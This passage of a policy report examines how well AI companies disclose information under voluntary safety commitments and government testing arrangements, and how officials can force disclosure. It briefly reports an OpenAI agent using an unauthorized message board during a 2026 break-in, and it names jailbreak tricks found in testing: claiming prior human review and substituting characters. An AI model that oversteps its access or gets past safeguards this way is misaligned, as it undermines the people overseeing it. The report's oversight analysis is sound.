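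The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 items (83.3 percent), followed by Anthropic (80), Google (76.7), Microsoft (73.3), and Amazon and Meta (66.7 each). The other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent, and Apple came last with 13.3. The paper lists Adobe's score as 36.7 percent, but the group averages are correct only if Adobe scored 50. It also lists the average for protecting model weights as both 17 and 22.9 percent. Only 17 fits the individual scores, since 11 companies scored zero and none passed more than two of the three items.

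These scores measure what companies publish, as the paper acknowledges. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, promised publication. The six highest scorers are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that issues technical reports partly to help members meet commitments like these. They may behave better than the other companies, or they may just employ more people to document their work.

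This objection is strongest for security, because a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights would help a thief. The paper argues that some disclosure must be possible, since at least one company passed every security item. That seems right. A company reveals very little by stating that it has a program for detecting insider threats, yet only Anthropic had done so.

The study's scores are also too high in places. The commitment on watermarks and other ways to identify AI-made audio and images scored highest, at 92.2 percent, but eight of the companies made no models that generate audio or images and passed automatically. Leaving out their 32 marks lowers the overall average from 53 to 50 percent. Companies also got credit for a good step even when they did something else that worked against the same goal. Meta got the mark for protecting children because it works with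 child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The "not applicable" and "partly kept" marks would reduce both problems. No scoring scheme can fix the other problems caused by the wording of the commitments. For example, companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, and reasonable people will disagree about what that requires.

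Companies scored poorly on the items closest to government oversight. Only two of the 16 companies passed the item on sharing information with government. The average score for offering rewards to outsiders who report flaws was 34.4 percent, and eight companies scored zero.

Asking directly gets a statement more reliably than searching for one, at least from the largest companies. In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories about their progress, and all but Inflection answered. The answers were brief, though, and the magazine's reporter found less evidence of progress on information sharing and public reporting than on testing and watermarks. The later scores show broadly the same pattern.

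### Three chances to report on the elections accord

The 27 signatories of the 2024 elections accord made eight promises, some of which were worded in ways that made them hard to audit. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines deceptive election content fairly carefully, including false claims about when and where to vote, but is much vaguer about how companies would respond to it. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* reported that the companies promised "swift and proportionate responses" but did not commit to banning or removing deepfakes.

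The signatories had three chances to report: Senator Warner's letters of May 2024, a progress update for the accord's website that September, and the Brennan Center's email in December. According to the Brennan Center, 85 percent gave Warner some information, counting Microsoft's reply as also covering GitHub and LinkedIn. Fewer than half sent an update for the website, and 12 of 27, or 44 percent, answered the center's email.

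A senator therefore got almost twice the reply rate of a nonprofit, from nearly the same companies on the same subject. Warner's committee role probably explains some of the gap. The center may also have received fewer replies because it wrote a week before Christmas, after the US election, to companies that had already answered once or twice. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok replied all three times.

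The emails show how differently companies treated one request. ElevenLabs replied the same day with a link to an update it had already published. Arm, which designs processors, sent one paragraph on the day of the deadline. Schrantz sent Amazon's answer 12 days late, and it didn't address the numbered commitments or mention elections. The center also made a small mistake, giving the deadline as "Monday, January 16th", which was a Thursday, so Arm had to ask which day it meant.

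The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), an appendix, contains the scoring rules. The center rated each promise as met, partly met, or "not met or no information provided", and marked it "not applicable" for companies whose products were unrelated to it. The center accepted the companies' claims without checking them.

Google's ratings for educating the public depended on how much detail it gave. In its update for the accord's website, Google mentioned its support for media literacy in general terms and got a "partly met". In its reply to Warner, it described election information panels and a €25 million contribution, and got a "met", although its conduct was the same in both cases. The center sensibly used each company's best rating across the three reports, but even a "met" means only that the company described its work in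 detail.

The lowest rating is harder to interpret. In 65.5 percent of cases, the company had sent no report, and in the rest, its report didn't address the promise being rated. All of these ratings should be read as "no evidence", since the center didn't look for proof that a company had failed to act. The center's main proposal for future accords is sound. Signatories would pay into a common fund for audits, and independent experts would supervise the auditors.

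### Counting published safety frameworks

A promise to publish a document by a certain date is much easier to check. In 2023, before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading labs to publish their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so in the days before the summit opened on November 1. Donelan had asked a few companies for a single document, and the British government was about to host their executives in front of the world's press. Few requesters will have these advantages. The government also published its own list of good safety practices, and at least one group of researchers scored the companies against it.

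At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies formally agreed to the commitments in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By the following summit, held in Paris in February 2025, each company was to publish a framework explaining how it would evaluate and manage severe risks from its models.

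METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that, soon after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, although xAI's was only a draft. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework limited to AI that runs on its devices. The publication rate is 60 percent without those two and 70 percent with them. METR's later counts list the same 12 companies and the same six, so any consequences of missing the deadline don't seem to have been enough to make the six publish.

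The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers evidence up to June 3, 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated fuller frameworks. Reviewers for the institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, wrote that the frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes the decisions. They also connected the updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. If they are right, the 2026 versions resulted mostly from legal pressure rather than from the Seoul promise.

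Counting documents can hide all this. An auditor with more time could split the Seoul promise into perhaps five items, such as whether the framework includes a measurable threshold and whether it specifies what the company will do when a model crosses it. The same 12 companies would then probably get very different scores.

### The Hiroshima reports

In 2023 the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large rich democracies, agreed on an 11-point code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through talks known as the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy research body of mostly wealthy countries, opened a voluntary reporting framework for the code. Organizations describe their practices in writing, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. Of the schemes covered here, this framework is the closest to a standing information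 request, because organizations answer set questions and are invited to update their answers every year.

Nineteen organizations took part in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The OECD's list shows 25 reports published by the end of 2025 and another 35 in 2026 up to November 19. These 60 reports come from 44 organizations. Each year has one unnamed American entry, which is probably Google's.

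This growth is weak evidence about frontier labs, because anyone may take part. Participants include many small consultancies and a preparatory school in South Korea, which has reported twice. Ten French organizations reported in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency, up from none in 2025. Among the companies that build leading models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, and Google probably did too. Amazon reported only in 2025, and Meta, xAI and Mistral have not reported. Only six of the 20 Seoul signatories are on the list.

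Some companies also stop reporting. Nine of the 25 reports from 2025 had no successor by mid-November 2026. The OECD (2026) had launched a revised version of the framework that June and encouraged organizations to report by September 1. Anyone using the list for oversight could write to the nine organizations and ask why they stopped.

The OECD does not review or verify the reports that organizations send, and it tells them to leave out anything confidential. An official can use the reports to compare how two labs describe their practices, or to catch a lab contradicting itself from one year to the next, but they won't contain anything a lab wants to hide.

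### When a company drops a promise

In 2018, after employees protested a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published a set of AI principles. The principles listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. On February 4, 2025, Google replaced them with a version that had no such list. In the new version, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

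Google had made this promise to the public and its own staff, not to a government, but a company could drop a promise to the White House in the same way. Human rights groups and some Google employees criticized the change.

The change also removed a test that auditors could use. A contract, a leak or a court filing could show whether Google builds AI for weapons, but Google can always say that it exercises "appropriate human oversight."

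In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute urged Anthropic to reverse changes it had made in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026. Anthropic still came first in the institute's ranking, with a C+.

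Companies have a reasonable defense for revising their commitments. A safety policy written in 2023 may be wrong about 2026 models, and a company that can never revise a promise will make fewer of them. A lab that pauses alone may also let a less careful rival take the lead. These arguments support changing a promise publicly, with notice and reasons, but not on the day a company wants to do what it had ruled out.

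An auditor who finds a dropped promise should record the date of the change, put the old and new wording side by side, and keep scoring the company's conduct before that date against the old text. The auditor should also send the company a short letter, which could ask who approved the change, whether the company did anything in the previous year that the old wording would have forbidden, and whether it told the government that received the promise. Future commitments could require a company to announce a withdrawal 60 days ahead.

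Nobody has formally ended the White House commitments. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but not the companies' promises, which the signatories said they intend to follow until regulations on the same issues take effect. An official could still write to any of the 16 companies and ask whether it considers itself bound.

### An earlier scheme that could estimate who stayed silent

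All these audits begin with a list of companies that signed something, so they can't show how much relevant information nobody reported. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced that problem with nanoscale materials, whose particles are so small, usually under 100 nanometers, that they can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. This is one of the few cases where an agency tried to measure how much information went unreported.

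In January 2008 EPA launched a voluntary program with two parts. In the basic part, EPA asked companies to send, within six months, whatever they already knew about their materials. In the second part, it asked them to help produce new safety tests. EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and its staff promoted the program at over 30 meetings.

According to the EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), 16 companies and trade associations had reported on 91 materials by the six-month deadline, and 29 had reported on 123 by December 8, 2008. If every participant came from EPA's contact list, fewer than one in five of those contacted took part. Four companies agreed to consider new testing. A similar British program had received 11 submissions since 2006.

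EPA then estimated what was missing, using the company Nanowerk's database of nanomaterials for sale and an inventory of consumer products kept by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. It removed entries outside the program's scope and grouped the rest by chemical. It counted a chemical as commercial if Nanowerk listed at least five forms of it or if it appeared in one consumer product. Combined with the submissions to the program, this gave 91 commercial chemicals that companies made in nanoscale form.

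Companies had reported on 28 of the 91, so 69 percent were missing, slightly more than the "nearly two-thirds" in EPA's conclusions. Only 15 of the 28 were reported as being in commercial production, and reports on the other 13 concerned research samples. If only those 15 are counted, 84 percent were missing.

The gap was wider for individual materials, because one chemical can come in many sizes and shapes. EPA estimated that companies had not reported about 90 percent of the materials likely to be on sale. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* (2009) put the total at more than 1,000. In a correction to a blog post, the group raised that total to more than 1,800, which would mean companies had reported around 7 percent.

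These figures are all imprecise. The databases overstated the gap by including foreign sellers and some products that the law exempts, and understated it by missing products whose makers didn't advertise the nanomaterials in them. EPA chose the threshold of five forms. Still, most materials would remain unreported even with a modest error in either direction.

EPA nevertheless judged that the program "can be considered successful". That judgment had some basis, since in less than a year EPA had learned things it would not otherwise have known, such as which materials were still in research. But the submissions contained very few toxicity studies, which EPA needed most, and EPA concluded that most companies weren't inclined to test voluntarily. It also couldn't tell whether participants had reported everything they made. The Environmental Defense Fund had predicted this problem, because the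 program was designed without a way to measure how complete the reporting was.

EPA already had the legal power to require reports, but it did not propose a rule until April 2015. It finished the rule, *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017), in January 2017. The rule took effect that August, and existing manufacturers then had a year to report.

| | Voluntary program | Mandatory rule |
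|---|---|---|
| Period counted | January to December 2008 | August 2017 to May 2025 |
| Who had to report | Nobody | Manufacturers and processors with sales of at least $11 million a year, with exemptions |
| Reports received | 123 materials, from 29 companies and associations | 90 notifications |
| Safety information | Few toxicity studies | Existing health and safety information that the company had or could reasonably find |
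| Estimated share missing | About 90 percent of commercial materials | Unknown |

The figure of 90 comes from Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials*. The two numbers don't measure the same thing, so they don't show that the law did worse than the voluntary request. The rule exempted information that companies had already provided under the voluntary program. It also exempted most materials that they had reported to EPA as new chemicals since 2005, and EPA has received almost 300 such notices.

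Even so, the rule seems to have brought in far fewer reports than EPA expected. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reported that EPA expected 285 respondents a year after the first round. JD Supra reported a total of 78 notifications in May 2021, so only 12 more arrived in the next four years. EPA may have overestimated the number of new materials, the exemptions may have covered most of them, or companies may not be complying. EPA doesn't seem to have repeated its 2009 comparison, which would help distinguish these explanations. Anyone drafting a reporting duty for AI labs should plan for such a comparison from the start.

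Unlike nanomaterial makers, frontier labs are few and well known, so a missing company is easy to spot, as METR's list of six shows. It is harder to tell what participating companies leave out, a problem EPA also had. A lab can publish a framework, file a Hiroshima report and answer a senator's letter, and outsiders still won't know how many incidents or worrying test results it omitted.

EPA's method could help here if overseers had a second source. For example, victims, hosting companies and security researchers might independently discover ten incidents involving a lab's models, four of which the lab had already disclosed. The lab's disclosures would then seem to cover about 40 percent of incidents, so if it had disclosed 20 in all, the true number would probably be closer to 50. This estimate assumes that outsiders are as likely to find a disclosed incident as a hidden one. That is doubtful,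 because it is harder for a lab to hide an incident that outsiders have noticed, and the real total would then be higher than 50.

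## Voluntary access to unreleased models for government testers

Under a testing agreement, government testers can try a frontier lab's model themselves, often before any customer can. For questions about a model's abilities, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network, their results are far better evidence than a lab's reply to a senator, because the reply contains only the lab's own description of the model, and the company's lawyers can't edit the test results.

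Government testers also have knowledge and resources that companies lack. OpenAI writes in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that no private company can replicate the government's classified intelligence, its expertise in defending against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, or its secure computing environments.

Testers can't learn from a new model how often earlier models overstepped their limits or whether employees warned executives about it. Officials still have to ask the companies for that information, as Casar's group did with OpenAI and Anthropic.

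### How access works at CAISI

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, and CAISI inherited them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then, CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan.

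Developers frequently provide CAISI with versions of a model whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and testers who saw only the refusals wouldn't learn what a user could do after getting past them. Testers from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through a task force that CAISI runs. The agreements allow tests in classified settings and also cover models already on the market.

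The clearest public example of a result comes from Anthropic's work with CAISI. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that this work showed people could bypass a model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed something or by substituting characters, and that Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That number is hard to interpret because it seems to cover tests both before and after release, and NIST did not say how many were in each group or whether any company changed or delayed a release because of one. SecureWorld suggests judging CAISI by whether its work changes what companies release, which seems right. An outsider could ask CAISI how many tests it finished before release, how many of those found a serious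 problem, and how many of the problems the company fixed before release, all of which CAISI could answer without naming a model.

The trade publication also wrote that every major American frontier lab now took part, but the five companies it named did not include Meta, which also builds frontier models.

The company decides which version the testers get and when, and CAISI decides how to test it. NIST announced the agreements without publishing their terms, so outsiders don't know whether a company must offer every major model, how many days the testers have, or whether the company can object to a finding before CAISI publishes it.

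The White House decides whether CAISI can publish its model reviews. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to pause public reports on those reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited The Wall Street Journal. Without reports like those the institute published in 2024, an auditor has to rely on the company or the agency to confirm that a test happened.

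CAISI's position is also weak. It has no permanent legal standing, so an administration could reshape or close it without asking Congress. Before the May agreements, White House officials pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. A company deciding whether to trust CAISI with an unreleased model can't be sure who will run it next year.

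### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain set up its institute around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. It too tests models before release under voluntary arrangements with leading developers, and it ran the published 2024 tests jointly with its American counterpart. In a law firm briefing, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe the British government's role as more institutionalized than the American government's.

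The institute's access has still been uneven. Five months after the summit, the press reported that most of the leading labs had not yet let it test a model before release, and that Google DeepMind had allowed only some access. In 2025, Google reportedly gave the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public. The institute had no legal power to require earlier access in either case. Testing after release can still find flaws to fix, but it can't affect the decision to release, which is the main reason for wanting early access.

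American policy may now hinder the British testers. The Washington Times (2026) reported that AI companies feared a long exclusive window for the US government could stop them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. The final order has a shorter window, but in August it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify for early access under the new American framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework rules out sharing models with other governments.

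### The framework under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. An earlier draft would have invited companies to give the government 90 days of early access, and Trump canceled a signing event planned for May 21 because he did not like the text. The Washington Times reported that Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and former White House adviser David Sacks opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it.

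The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is building would count. If so, it may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", organizations that get the model early and that the government helps choose. The order doesn't compel companies to share anything, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted, and it rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license.

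| Decision | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models testers see | The company, by agreement with CAISI | The NSA director decides which models count; the company decides whether to offer them |
| When testers get access | Before or after release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| What they test for | National security risks in general | Cyber capabilities |
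| What the public learns | Published reports until the June 2026 pause | The benchmark is classified |
| What the company may withhold | Anything it has not agreed to share | Anything, including the model |

Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still fit the order's wording. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreement. The order doesn't mention CAISI. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a consulting role, but the NSA decides which models count.

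Pre-release testing would also have missed the danger in the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in, which happened during one of OpenAI's own tests. A government review timed to a product launch may start well after a lab has begun using a model internally.

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported that Reuters got no details on how officials would report results or which metrics they would use. On August 4, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror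 evaluations already under way.

Companies that were left out could not see the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller labs complained and critics warned that the government might be giving some companies a head start. By September, a coalition from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that the public would not learn which companies the framework covered, which criteria officials used or who the trusted partners were. The White House still had not published it as of October 13.

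The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Publishing it could show attackers which skills worry the government most and let a company train a model to score just below the threshold. Neither reason justifies hiding the procedure. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests a workable compromise in which the tests stay classified but officials publish a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether to expect a review. For now, a developer can only find out by approaching the government, as the newsletter writer hightechir points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*.

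Sam Altman's public praise for the government's review of GPT-6 Astra is one sign that companies are taking part, but it doesn't show how long the testers had the model or what they found.

On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary commitment, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The audits are to be independent, and Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Independent audits could be valuable, but nothing in these accounts suggests that government testers will get more access to the models.

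### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power: export controls, which limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. On June 12 it directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, effective immediately, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. This account comes from a letter by five senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).

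The department cited a national security concern but did not say what it was. It turned out to be a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), which the senators described as narrow. On June 26, after two weeks of private negotiation, the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them.

*Check Before Launch*, a paper by the think tank Third Way that argues for mandatory testing, adds that another company had found the jailbreak and alerted officials who had not been involved in earlier safety evaluations. By this account, the directive did not result from a systematic evaluation or from a finding that Fable 5 was riskier than other models. If so, the government's own testers had little to do with its most drastic intervention so far.

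The directive's terms also seem to cover testers at the UK AI Security Institute who are not American citizens. Unless the department made an exception, an order meant to protect security would have shut out an allied government's safety testers.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The liberal think tank argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every lab, and that the administration is punishing companies that don't comply with its requests. Later events support the claim about a threat well. The claim about punishment fits the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses better than it fits the events of June. Anthropic had an agreement with CAISI, and neither the senators nor Third Way suggests that it had withheld a model.

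### Choice or fear

Companies seem to have signed the testing agreements mostly by choice. OpenAI and Anthropic signed almost two years before the June directive, and the other three signed more than five weeks before it. They had business reasons to do so. Levi and colleagues warn that a lab that stays out of the new framework may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. Taking part also lets a lab help define what counts as safe. According to a Council on Foreign Relations assessment quoted by hightechir, labs would probably join the framework "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later".

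The companies therefore chose to give testers access partly in response to possible regulation. CAISI announced the May agreements a day after The New York Times reported that the administration was considering mandatory reviews. A day is too short to negotiate an agreement, but the companies may well have heard about the idea earlier.

OpenAI's actions after June 12 look much more like fear. It had just watched a rival lose two products overnight. It had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. No public order required the delay. Altman announced it as bad news, describing a "limited preview instead of the open access launch we were planning on". Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. OpenAI reportedly supported the earlier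 draft of the executive order, so it doesn't object to all government review, but it clearly did not want this restriction.

Neither motive makes access dependable. A company that shares models for commercial advantage may stop when the advantage shrinks, or when a competitor gains by releasing models without waiting for government tests. A company that shares out of fear will probably continue while the threat is credible, but it has a reason to share as little as the government will accept, perhaps a few days with a version whose safeguards are still on.

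The June directive may also have made labs less willing to tell government testers about weaknesses they find themselves, since a reported flaw led to two models being taken off the market worldwide. Competitors, by contrast, have an incentive to report a rival's jailbreak to the right official, because doing so might get the rival's product withdrawn. But labs also now have a stronger reason to fix jailbreaks before launch. CAISI could check which effect on labs is larger by comparing how many days of access companies gave it, and how often they removed the safeguards, before and after June 12.

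A lab probably can't resist a directive like this by relying on the case law about coercive requests, since the department was using a legal power and not just asking. It might have a stronger case if it could show that the government was retaliating against it for something it had said.

### Flexible arrangements or a statute

The administration's main argument for voluntary arrangements is that they don't slow American companies down. When Trump dropped the earlier draft, he spoke of the country's lead over China and said, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way," Newsday reported. At the September signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

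Flexibility helps testers too. Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April 2026, and by early August the government had finished a framework for reviewing such models. Congress rarely acts that fast. A law passed a few years ago might also have set the wrong threshold, such as one based only on computing power. CAISI rewrote its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic without new legislation, and NIST says it drafted the current ones so it could respond quickly as AI advances.

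Five Democratic senators argued for a statute on August 3. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to six senior officials, including the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce. They accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns about Anthropic's models, but objected that nobody could predict what it would do next. They warned that developers might delay releases, customers might avoid building on American models, and allies might switch to Chinese ones.

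The senators offered two pieces of evidence that this was already happening. After the June 12 directive, the stock price of a Chinese lab under US trade restrictions roughly doubled. And Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in, because American models would not help enough. The stock price is weak evidence, since stocks rise for many reasons. The Hugging Face case shows a problem with the labs' own safeguards, and the senators only suggest that opaque government pressure makes labs too cautious. Their argument about predictability is sound without either example.

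The senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework". The Center for American Progress similarly wants limits on the government. It accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to override the decision. Several bills before Congress would set rules for frontier models.

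A statute could also keep much of the flexibility of voluntary access. Congress could require labs to provide access for a minimum number of days and give them a right to appeal, while letting experts design the tests and change them as needed. Labs that now volunteer more might then hand over only what the law specifies. The change would still be worthwhile, because testers could count on the minimum even from a lab that had fallen out with the White House or lost interest in federal contracts.

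The senators' letter was also an informal request. They were members of the minority party, and in the Justice Department's view, the officials they wrote to did not have to answer. The senators asked nine questions, set a 30-day deadline, and requested an unclassified response with a classified annex if necessary. Their first question was about the public process and standards for restricting a model, and ten weeks later the framework was still secret.

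The most useful question is the seventh. It asks which legal authority officials rely on when they tell a company, "formally or informally", to modify a model and raise the prospect of export controls if it doesn't. This is close to the pressure that critics see behind the GPT-5.6 delay. But none of the nine questions asks for a date or a count, so officials could answer all of them in general terms. A version that is harder to evade would be:

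> Since June 2, 2026, on which dates has any agency asked an AI developer to delay, limit or change the release of a model? For each date, please name the agency and any legal authority it cited, and say whether anyone mentioned export controls.

The companies could confirm or dispute the dates, and an answer would not have to describe any model's weaknesses.

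## What has forced disclosure when companies did not answer

A company that ignores a letter or evades its questions may still have to give up the information. An agency can follow its request with a subpoena, a state can sue, and sometimes an employee or a victim publishes the facts before any official takes action. The table lists routes to disclosure roughly in order of how much control they leave the company over what it reveals, from most to least.

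| Route | Case | Time taken | What came out | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency request, then a subpoena | EPA and Halliburton, 2010 | 2 months from request to subpoena | Data on fracking fluids | Chemicals claimed as trade secrets |
| Committee inquiry | Hawley and OpenAI, 2026 | 3 weeks allowed | Nothing public | Whether OpenAI answered |
| Committee subpoena | House Judiciary Committee and Meta, 2022–2023 | 7 months from the first letter | Internal emails | Whatever the committee chose not to publish |
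| Section 6(b) orders | FTC and AI partnerships, 2024–2025 | 12 months | The general terms of the deals | Who had agreed to some of the terms |
| State subpoena | California and OpenAI, 2026 | 47 days from subpoena to lawsuit | A figure of over 80 incidents | Nearly all the details |
| Court discovery | Musk and OpenAI, 2024–2025 | 15 months from the lawsuit | Testimony about a board dispute | Sealed documents |
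| Stock-market filing | Microsoft, 2024 | 7 days from detection | A break-in to executives' email | The number of accounts |
| Leak | Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | 23 months after a senator's question | The rules themselves | Research on young users |
| Victim's disclosure | Hugging Face and OpenAI, 2026 | 5 days to OpenAI's admission | The July break-in | Other incidents |

### Halliburton and the eight companies that agreed

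The clearest contrast between a request and a subpoena comes from the oil and gas industry. In 2010, at the urging of Congress, the Environmental Protection Agency was starting to study whether hydraulic fracturing (fracking) could contaminate drinking water. Fracking companies pump fluid underground at high pressure to release gas and oil, and its recipes were largely secret.

On September 9 EPA wrote to nine companies that did this work, asking what was in the fluids, what they knew about the health effects, how they ran their sites and where the sites were. It gave them 30 days to send the information and seven days to say whether they would send all of it. EPA added that it expected them to cooperate and was prepared to use its legal powers if they didn't.

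On November 9 EPA announced that eight of the nine companies had agreed to answer fully and on time. The same day it subpoenaed the ninth, Halliburton, which protested that it had already handed over nearly 5,000 pages and that a full answer could require about 50,000 spreadsheets. EPA's later reports drew on data from all nine companies, which together had fractured nearly 25,000 wells in about a year.

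EPA sent all nine companies the same questions on the same day, so the case is closer to an experiment than anything in the AI record. Because the letter included a threat, the case shows that a believable threat can leave an agency with only one subpoena to issue, not that eight in nine companies will answer a voluntary request. Halliburton's complaint about the burden may also have been partly fair, and it did send 5,000 pages, but EPA was right to judge the company by what was missing.

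The seven-day question is worth copying because asking a company first for a yes or no on whether it will comply reveals a refusal weeks before the deadline, and answering takes the company almost no effort. A requester who asks only for the information can't tell until the deadline which companies are refusing and which are just slow.

Even so, EPA did not publish its final assessment until December 2016, more than six years after the letters, and trade-secret claims still kept some chemicals' names from the public.

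### Committee inquiries with a subpoena in reserve

On September 10, 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI as chair of the Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management. He gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions and hand over documents. Hawley objected that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its August report on the Hugging Face break-in, Axios reported.

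Hawley built his case largely from that report. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that the evidence for Hawley's charge of recklessness came from OpenAI. OpenAI had written that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, that staff did not understand the implications, and that cybersecurity tests resumed in July. Pointing to published material can therefore backfire on a company, because a detailed report helps the next investigator ask better questions.

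Neither Hawley nor OpenAI seems to have announced whether the company answered by October 1. It may have sent a full reply that the subcommittee has kept private, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the inquiry worked.

Hawley's request had more force than the one from Casar's group. He made it as a majority-party subcommittee chair and described it as an investigation, so a false answer would carry legal risk. But under the usual Senate practice, he would need the ranking member's agreement or a vote to issue a subpoena. The queries that Democratic senators sent OpenAI around the same time suggest he might get that support.

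In an earlier House inquiry, voluntary requests were followed by subpoenas once the lawmaker who sent them became a committee chair. In December 2022 Jim Jordan, then the senior Republican on the House Judiciary Committee, asked five technology companies for documents on whether federal officials had pushed them to suppress speech. He was in the minority and could not compel them to respond. Republicans took control of the House in January, Jordan became chair, and on February 15, 2023 he subpoenaed the companies' chief executives for the documents.

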